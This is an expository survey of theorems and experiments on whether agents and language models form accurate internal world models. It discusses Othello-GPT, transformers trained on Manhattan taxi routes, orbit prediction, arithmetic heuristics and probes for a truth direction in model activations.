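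Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since they determine what the agent does. But the activations for one goal only have to determine one choice. The information in the world model could be spread across the agent's responses to thousands of goals, without any single pattern of activations containing it. Harding's conditions for representation would then not be met.

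Still, separate rules take much more storage than the probabilities. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 values of *r* for each, the robot would need to store 200,000 choices, whereas 1,900 numbers are enough to specify all the probabilities. If a trained agent does well on goals it never encountered in training, it probably uses something more like the 1,900 numbers. This is a good argument, but it relies on economy of storage and on generalisation, which the theorem does not cover.

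The number of goals the agent has also matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify 1,900 probabilities with any precision. Like the theorems above, the result does not establish what form this information takes inside the agent.

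Researchers who infer a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour can also end up with an inaccurate one if they assume that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. For example, if an agent always takes a bad route through a maze, its behaviour would be perfect in an imaginary maze where the good route is blocked. Researchers therefore have to check a model that fits the agent's behaviour against the environment itself.

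### A coin with an unknown bias

A language model has to guess at the unseen process that produced its text. As a simple example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. A predictor is given the results but not which coin was picked.

Coin A produces two heads with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and coin B with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so after two heads the probability that the coin is A is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The probability that the next toss is heads is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

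| Tosses so far | Probability that it is coin A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tails, tails | 0.06 | 0.24 |

An optimal predictor must distinguish two heads from two tails, because they require different predictions, but it doesn't have to remember the order in which one head and one tail came up.

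The middle column gives the best degrees of belief given the evidence, but these can still mislead. After two heads, for example, the coin is B about 6% of the time. The degree of belief in the table is accurate only in the sense that no other would get a better Brier score on average.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a general version of the point about memory. The proof covers agents that see only part of their environment, may act randomly, and only have to do well on average. The agent makes even-money bets on what it will observe. The more often its memory confuses histories that call for opposite and confident bets, the more bets it must lose. For example, an agent that is in the same state after two heads as after two tails has to bet the same way in both cases. When the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, while an agent that can tell them apart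 wins 76%.

But a good bet doesn't reveal how confident the agent is. The agent should bet on heads whether the probability is 0.76 or 0.6, and Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this kind can't in general reveal the probabilities. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on heads and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Where a good agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability, just as it did for the doctor and the robot. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the typical error is at most 0.05. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

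### What transformers store about a hidden process

Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction, has a similar result for sequences. Roughly, the best predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different probabilities for the whole future, even if they lead to the same probabilities for the next symbol. For example, a sequence could be made of groups of three digits, where the first two are each randomly 0 or 1, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first is, but a predictor that didn't store the first couldn't predict the third.

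The result applies to networks that carry a single state forward and can't look back at earlier input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can use attention to look back at earlier text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether the result also holds for transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state affects each symbol and may change from one symbol to the next. The coin is a simple example whose state never changes. Let *η* be the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and let *T*ₓ be a table of the probabilities of producing symbol *x* and moving from one state to another. After *x*, the best new list is *ηT*ₓ divided by the sum of its entries. For the coin, a first head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.1),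 and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.2).

For one process with three hidden states, the best degrees of belief form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations as vectors of 64 numbers and recovered the fractal by using linear regression to predict the best degrees of belief from the activations. When they shuffled which degrees of belief went with which sequence, the pattern disappeared, so the regression wasn't producing it by itself.

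They also trained a transformer on the process with groups of three digits, which has 36 different sets of best degrees of belief. The distances between the model's internal states closely matched the distances between the best degrees of belief (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). So the model had kept information beyond what predicting the next digit requires.

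This is good evidence that prediction training can produce internal states that match the best degrees of belief, but the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The researchers also didn't test how the models update these states. And optimal prediction doesn't require storing the degrees of belief in a form that linear regression can read. The researchers mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the groups of three digits perfectly without doing so.

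*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the work to large open models by putting sequences from hidden Markov models in their prompts. Linear methods could again read the best degrees of belief from the activations, and changing the activations affected the predictions. But the next prediction is a linear function of the degrees of belief. For the coin, the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of coin A. An intervention that seems to change the model's belief about the coin might therefore only change a stored prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites some evidence that beliefs and predictions can be separate. Transformers trained on constrained random walks first summarise the past and then compute the prediction from the summary.

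All of these sequences are artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a transformer that can track a hidden state in a toy language may not do so in a real one, and proposes a test that hides such a state in natural-looking text.

### A model of the text might not be a model of the world

Even a perfect predictor may not have a model of the world. A computer program could produce the sequence of heads and tails without any coins by counting its own outputs and printing "heads" with probability 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head, 0.76 after two heads, and so on. The statistics would be the same, so the best predictor would make the same distinctions whether the data came from coins or the program. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect transformers to represent the smallest one,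 which may not be the one that produced the data.

People write ordinary text, so the best prediction of it can be the writers' mistake, as with the doctors who blamed ulcers on stress. A model could predict a newspaper's horoscopes perfectly, and its success would be no evidence about whether the planets affect people's lives. We can't learn from the theorems how close a model of the text comes to a model of the world, because that depends on the writers.

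Cifuentes raises a similar problem for agents. In the theorem for agents that see only part of their environment, success depends on what happens, whether or not the agent observes it. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A language model trained on raters' approval is in something like this position.

### When tracking the world doesn't pay

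In some mathematical models, a system can do better by ignoring evidence about the world. In the 1990s the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Elliott Sober studied when an organism should respond to evidence and when it should always do the same thing. Christopher Stephens later extended this approach to beliefs and desires.

Suppose a rabbit hears rustling in a bush, and the cause is a fox 5% of the time. The rabbit loses 1 unit of energy if it runs from a harmless noise and 100 if it stays put near a fox. A rabbit that always runs loses 0.95 units on average. Another rabbit runs only when the noise sounds like a fox, and is right 80% of the time whether or not there is one. It does worse, losing 0.2 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.19 units on average. To do better than the first rabbit, it would have to be right more than about 84% of the time, and more often still if listening carefully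 took energy.

This shows that success at one task need not involve tracking anything, but not that accurate beliefs would be harmful. A rabbit that knew how unreliable its hearing was, and weighed the consequences correctly, would also run every time. Stephens concluded that natural selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, though not all.

The "fitness beats truth" theorem, which Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues published around 2020, seems to go further. It compares two creatures that choose between options based on what they perceive. The "truth" creature works out the most likely state of the world for each option and chooses the option whose most likely state has the higher payoff. The "fitness" creature perceives only the expected payoff of each option and chooses the higher one. If we pick the payoffs and probabilities of the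 world's states at random, the fitness creature has the better strategy with probability at least (*k* − 3)/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of different perceptions a creature can have. This minimum is 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100.

The problem with the theorem is that the "truth" creature ignores its own uncertainty. Suppose a mushroom has a 60% chance of being edible and a 40% chance of being poisonous, and eating it gains 1 point if it's edible and loses 100 if it's poisonous. The truth creature assumes it's edible and eats it, for an average loss of 39.4 points. A creature with accurate degrees of belief could calculate that average and leave the mushroom alone, just as the fitness creature does. So the theorem shows that choosing by expected payoff beats acting on a best guess, which is much less surprising than fitness beating truth.

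The fitness creature still needs no representation of the world beyond payoffs, as long as the payoffs stay the same. Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that payoffs often change. Someone may want a stick for a campfire one day and for self-defence another, so its payoff changes even though it looks the same. In their evolutionary simulations, the perceptual systems that did best came to represent the world accurately as the number of independent goals increased. This fits the theorems about agents, in which accuracy also follows from having a variety of goals.

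Berke and colleagues' reply seems to favour accuracy for a general-purpose language model, because such a model has very many tasks. But those tasks are less independent if people's approval is the reward for all of them. An internal state that tracked what raters like would then be the equivalent of perceiving only fitness.

### Falsehoods about rarely seen facts

Even if accurate beliefs would help a model, its training text may not contain enough information to form them. Adam Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower bound on how often a model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could infer from a pattern. The bound uses the "singleton rate", the share of the training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If a model is well calibrated after prediction training, its error rate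 on such questions is at least roughly the singleton rate, minus corrections that are small when there is a lot of data and many possible wrong answers.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthday never appears. The model can only guess at these, and a guess is right about one time in 365. Since the training text contains birthdays and not admissions of ignorance, a model that imitates it well will usually name a date. The forerunner of this result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a similar lower bound under ideal conditions to show that models can make things up even when the training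 text contains no mistakes.

The theorem doesn't apply to Einstein's birthday, which appears in thousands of texts, or to a model that outputs "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists other sources of error, such as conspiracy theories in the training text and models badly suited to a task like counting letters.

The result concerns models' statements, which can differ from their beliefs. A model asked for someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is exactly right given its training data, and then state one of them because the software has to pick something. The statement would almost certainly be false, but the model would have no false belief about the birthday. Researchers would have to look at a model's probabilities or internal states to find out whether it has a false belief.

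Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study errors in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm sees more and more example strings from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. They prove that for some collections of possible languages, no algorithm is guaranteed to eventually stop making mistakes, but an algorithm can make them so rarely that the long-run error rate is zero. So in this setting, a success rate that approaches 100% doesn't mean that the algorithm has determined which strings belong to the language. The proof involves uncountably many possible languages and unlimited time, so it doesn't predict an error rate for any real model.

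## Experiments in which the correct internal model is known

Board games, street grids and sums have exact rules, so researchers can work out what an accurate internal state would contain at each step and measure how far a trained network's state departs from it. They can't do this for a language model trained on general text, because nobody has a complete and correct description of everything people write about. Most of the experiments use small transformers trained from scratch on a single domain.

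### An Othello board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of many discs, some of which may have changed several times.

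In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The lists give only the square of each move, such as "C5", without colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the random training set.

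They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong. A probe this flexible might compute the board itself rather than read it from the activations, but the same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the trained model must have done most of that computation.

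In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", a linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of the squares, up from about 75% with "black" and "white". The pattern for "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't convert it into a colour.

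To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If four moves were legal there, they took the model's four most probable moves and counted both the illegal ones and the legal ones that were missing. The unedited model averaged 2.68 errors and the edited model 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit that added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

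This meets the working standard about as well as any result could. The internal board state is right about nearly every square, the model uses it, and making it wrong about one square makes the predictions wrong for the real board in the expected way. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the model sometimes has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might find them. Edits to the internal board state still changed the predictions in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a shortcut.

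The result seems to hold across different networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that they matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that the features were very similar across the models.

Othello-GPT seems to compute its accurate representation of the board in a rather messy way. For example, one neuron follows the rule that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 have discs on them, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, so later layers have to correct the mistake. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

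A collection of heuristics can produce an accurate internal state. An Othello model can use many narrow rules to work out the state of the board and still succeed because it represents the board accurately, since it uses that representation to find legal moves.

### Valid directions and an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves doesn't by itself show that a model tracks anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, regardless of earlier moves, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

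They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, which their map represents as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consists of an origin, a destination, and a list of directions such as "north" and "southeast". The pickup and drop-off points in the underlying data came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from paths that would be shortest if traffic changed the street lengths, and some from random walks.

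All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model also gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The random-walk model passed for only 50% of the intersections and destinations tested, and the other two models passed for 10% or less. The test is strict because a model fails if even one of the 30 continuations doesn't meet this threshold.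 If continuations failed independently, a model that failed on just 2.3% of them would pass the test about half the time.

They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, adding a false street whenever a direction was impossible on the real map. The resulting map had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model did not just make occasional slips while using a correct map.

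Tests with detours showed that this could matter in practice. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. By contrast, 97% of the random-walk model's routes were still valid when half the turns were random, and 51% were valid when three quarters of the turns were the legal ones to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

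### Looking for the map inside the model

Vafa and colleagues inferred the impossible map from the model's outputs, so the model itself may use a different map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same random-walk model and found a much better map.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activations from the times the taxi was there. On new rides, the resulting patterns identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A probe trained to predict where a given turn leads was right 89.2% of the time for intersections not in its training data.

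To find out whether the model used the patterns, the researchers placed a taxi one turn from its destination. They then replaced the pattern for its current intersection in the model's activations with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

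Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, which would explain why its directions implied such a bad map. The model has to represent over 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation between their patterns lies in 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another one can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is.

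This happens mostly on rides that are unlike the training data. The random walks typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination in 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides, but in 5.4% of positions in this test.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the correct position to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This is good evidence that inaccuracies in the model's internal state had hurt its performance. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the probe for streets was wrong about one turn in ten, so calling the map "highly faithful" slightly overstates its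 accuracy.

They also found a state that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The model uses an accurate map of the streets to make legal turns and a rough estimate of direction to get the taxi to its destination.

The rebuttal applies only to the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues found that the two models trained on more direct routes did have poor internal maps. The table combines their measurements with the detour results of Vafa and colleagues.

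| Training routes | Number of routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Turns whose end point a probe could predict | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 12.7% | 23.5% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 31 million | 17.1% | 12.2% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99% | 100% |

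The shortest-path model is the clearest case in this literature of success without an accurate internal map. The model does have some information about its location, since the earlier probe identified its current intersection 91% of the time on average over ordinary rides. It also has information about compass direction. Together these are apparently enough to find the shortest route on ordinary rides, where the inaccurate map barely affects performance. But when one turn in ten is wrong, nearly every route fails.

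### The effect of more varied training

The difference between the taxi models suggests that varied training produces more accurate internal states. Random walks include many inefficient turns, so they give a model practice at recovering from such turns that efficient routes don't. This fits the theorems in which an agent's behaviour reveals an accurate world model only if the agent can handle many different goals or changes.

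More training data alone probably doesn't explain why the random-walk model had a better map. The model trained on varying traffic had over ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but its map was no better overall. The varying-traffic and random-walk models were the same size, at 1.5 billion parameters. The random-walk model had about three times as many routes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it would be surprising if that alone raised the share of identifiable intersections from 17% to nearly 100%.

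Othello shows the same contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested whether each of the two versions of Othello-GPT allowed the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board. The version trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the version trained on championship games almost never did. The test is a little unfair to the championship version because different openings may come from players with different styles, so a good predictor of expert play could reasonably predict different continuations from the same board.

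The failure on detours by the model trained on championship games is harder to explain away. When 10% of the moves were replaced with random legal ones, it produced a valid game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. But there were also nearly 180 times as many random games, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from their variety rather than their number.

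The training objective matters too. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi models, both trained on random walks. One learned only to predict the next turn, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state. A probe for streets was right 81.9% of the time on the first model and 94.8% on the second. Both smaller models had internal maps about as good as the large model's, but they handled detours better because they lost their place less often.

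Newer tests use chess, which has more complicated rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an adversary that chooses legal sequences of moves to make a model break the rules, which should find weaknesses that ordinary games rarely expose. It also varies the games and the training method. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for testing whether a network can reconstruct the exact board throughout a game, so researchers don't have to guess from its moves what it has tracked.

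### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

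They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, using correct forces from about 9,000 simulated two-body systems, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. The search found a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

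A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model might have had no way to work out the force. To allow for this, the researchers included two correct forces from each test system in the further training. The masses in a system don't change, so the model then only had to learn how the force depends on distance. They also tried systems with two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was wrong again.

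But this is less clearly a case of success without accuracy. To predict positions, its original task, the model needed the shape and timing of each orbit, which Kepler's ellipses provide, and its internal states may be very accurate about those. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) similarly distinguishes Kepler's geometric fits, which predict what happens next, from Newton's laws, which explain why. It adds that nobody had explained why the model failed to learn about gravity, and investigates the role of inductive biases, a network's tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

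The study measures how a model learns a new task, not which states it uses for the old one, which probably explains why its Othello results look so different from the earlier ones. The researchers gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves did no better than one with no prior training. Its internal board may still have been accurate and useful for predicting moves, and 100 examples may have been too few to teach it to use that board for another task.

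Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A model can group states this way and still have an accurate map, as the random-walk taxi model does. For 91% of intersections, its pattern of activations is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, but the patterns still differ enough to tell nearly all the intersections apart.

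Across five types of network, those that transferred better to the random labels were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as determining which player has more discs. Five is a small number, but the finding makes sense. Whether further training can draw on a model's accurate states matters to anyone who expects the model to do well on tasks it wasn't trained for.

### How language models do sums

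In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied ordinary language models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts of the network that produced the answer.

To find these parts, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different sum and measured how much this changed the answer. In the smaller Llama 3, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on sums it got right. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough.

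Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. An automatic procedure could match 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. The model gives the right answer because many neurons make that answer more likely at once. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third.

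Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. Their evidence is better than the evidence for most claims about heuristics, because it comes from changing the models' activations and not just from observing their mistakes. But it doesn't show that the models succeed without accurate internal states. The neuron for 150 to 180 is useful because the result is in that range when the neuron activates, and it can't respond correctly without information about both numbers. A probe could also read the final answer accurately from the later layers. The models combine many states, each accurate about one feature of the result, into a state that is accurate about the result itself. They lack a general method such as carrying digits.

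It is less clear how much this lack matters with larger numbers. The smaller Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, and the researchers used only arithmetic problems whose numbers and results stayed within that limit. They identified the important components using only problems that the models got right, but they also investigated when and why the heuristics fail to generalise. A bag of heuristics for small numbers might not help with a ten-digit multiplication, although a model can do that by writing out the steps or running a program.

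### From small models to language models

The Othello and taxi experiments show that a network trained only on prediction can learn and use an accurate internal state, but can also get impressive results without one. We therefore can't infer from a language model's success at a familiar task that it has an accurate model of the subject. Success after unexpected changes is better evidence, because the networks that coped with detours in these experiments were the ones with accurate internal maps and boards.

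The results from the best small models don't justify expecting the same accuracy from language models. The random-walk taxi model learned from 4.7 billion tokens, or nearly 480,000 for every street in its world, while a language model may encounter an obscure fact only once or twice. But a language model also handles far more kinds of task than any taxi model, and variety seems to help.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible were consistent in only 21% of cases. The researchers conclude that language models can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model.

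This conclusion now looks premature, because the same kind of test had also suggested that the random-walk taxi model lacked a good map. Each case in the puzzle test involved up to five comparisons, and one disagreement was enough to fail. If GPT-4 had understood the puzzles but made independent careless mistakes in 16% of its answers, it would have passed about 21% of the time. Researchers would have to examine the pattern of mistakes or the model's internals to tell carelessness from incoherence.

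Unlike ordinary text, the data in these experiments is also always right. Every Othello game follows the rules, and every taxi route uses real streets. The experiments therefore can't show whether a network would track the truth or what people write when the two differ. A dataset more like ordinary text would mix routes by drivers who know the city with routes by drivers who share a mistaken map. Researchers could then check whether the network's internal map matched Manhattan, the mistaken map, or both, depending on the driver.

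## Probes and interventions on language models

Researchers can check a chat assistant's internal states against a list of true and false sentences, though less completely than they checked Othello-GPT's against the board. If a language model represents truth in a general way, a probe should be able to find that representation, and changing it should change the model's output, as changing Othello-GPT's representation of one disc changed its moves.

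### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the first truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and ran them through Facebook's OPT 6.7b model. They trained a small neural network on the model's activations for five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth. The network did well, which suggested that it had learned something more general than facts about one subject.

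Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. The probes scored highest on a list of capitals that overlapped with the list of cities in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other subject |
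|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50%. The probe scored 37%, so it had found a real pattern, but one that usually gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". For example, it might have responded to how closely "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated. If it had done only that, it would have classified each negated fact the same way as the original and been right less than 20% of the time, so it had probably learned a mixture of patterns.

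Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. The result is evidence against these probes, but it doesn't show that LLaMA lacks an internal representation of truth, since a better probe might have found one.

### A probe trained on consistency

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *p*₊ is the probe's output for the statement and *p*₋ is its output for the negation, training minimises

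(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The left term is small when the probe's outputs for a claim and its negation add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The right term stops the probe from giving every sentence 0.5. The formula does not depend on which sentences are true.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. But accuracy was just 62% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the left-to-right design that most chat assistants use.

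On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's versions of the probe satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. The minimum is 50%, because anyone can reverse the answers of a probe that does worse. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the two groups' activations to the same average and spread, but this didn't hide the difference on these sentences.

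Even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't reveal how confident a model is. Training pushes the probe's outputs towards extreme values however confident the model is, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have an error of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have an error of 0.0001.

### "True" and "widely believed"

Both methods have a problem that better data on negated statements wouldn't solve. A probe trained on labels learns to predict them, and the statements people confidently label "true" are mostly ones that are widely believed. Azaria and Mitchell's list of scientific facts includes "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely believed but not clearly true. If that sentence is labeled "true", a probe that detects common belief will match the label, but one that detects truth may not.

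Suppose popular opinion is wrong about 20 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that reads popular opinion perfectly will score 98%, while a probe that reads truth with occasional errors might score 95%. The popular-opinion probe gets the higher overall score, and researchers can tell which probe reads truth only by comparing their answers on the 20 statements that popular opinion gets wrong.

Testing for consistency doesn't distinguish truth from popular opinion either. If most people believe that the earth is round, they also reject the claim that it isn't, so a mark for popular opinion can satisfy Burns and colleagues' formula as well as a mark for truth can. Levinstein and Herrmann show that this problem is general, because the probabilities of *A* and not-*A* add up to 1 for any claim *A*, including "this sentence is true and commonly believed".

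### Truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used cleaner data and simpler probes in response to the failures. It probed Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short statements that the models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

"The Geometry of Truth" first looked for where a model might represent whether a statement is true. The model was given several statements labelled true or false, then asked to label either "The city of Toronto is in Canada" or "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The experiment replaced one activation vector from the Chicago prompt with the corresponding vector from the Toronto prompt and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became. Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the whole prompt. The vectors at the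 city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, so the vectors at the end of the statement are the most likely to represent its truth.

One simple probe subtracts the average activation vector for false statements from the average for true ones. It then classifies a new statement by how far the statement's activation vector lies along the resulting direction. If the model represents truth as a single general property, a direction found using statements about one subject should also work for statements about others.

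It often did, particularly in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

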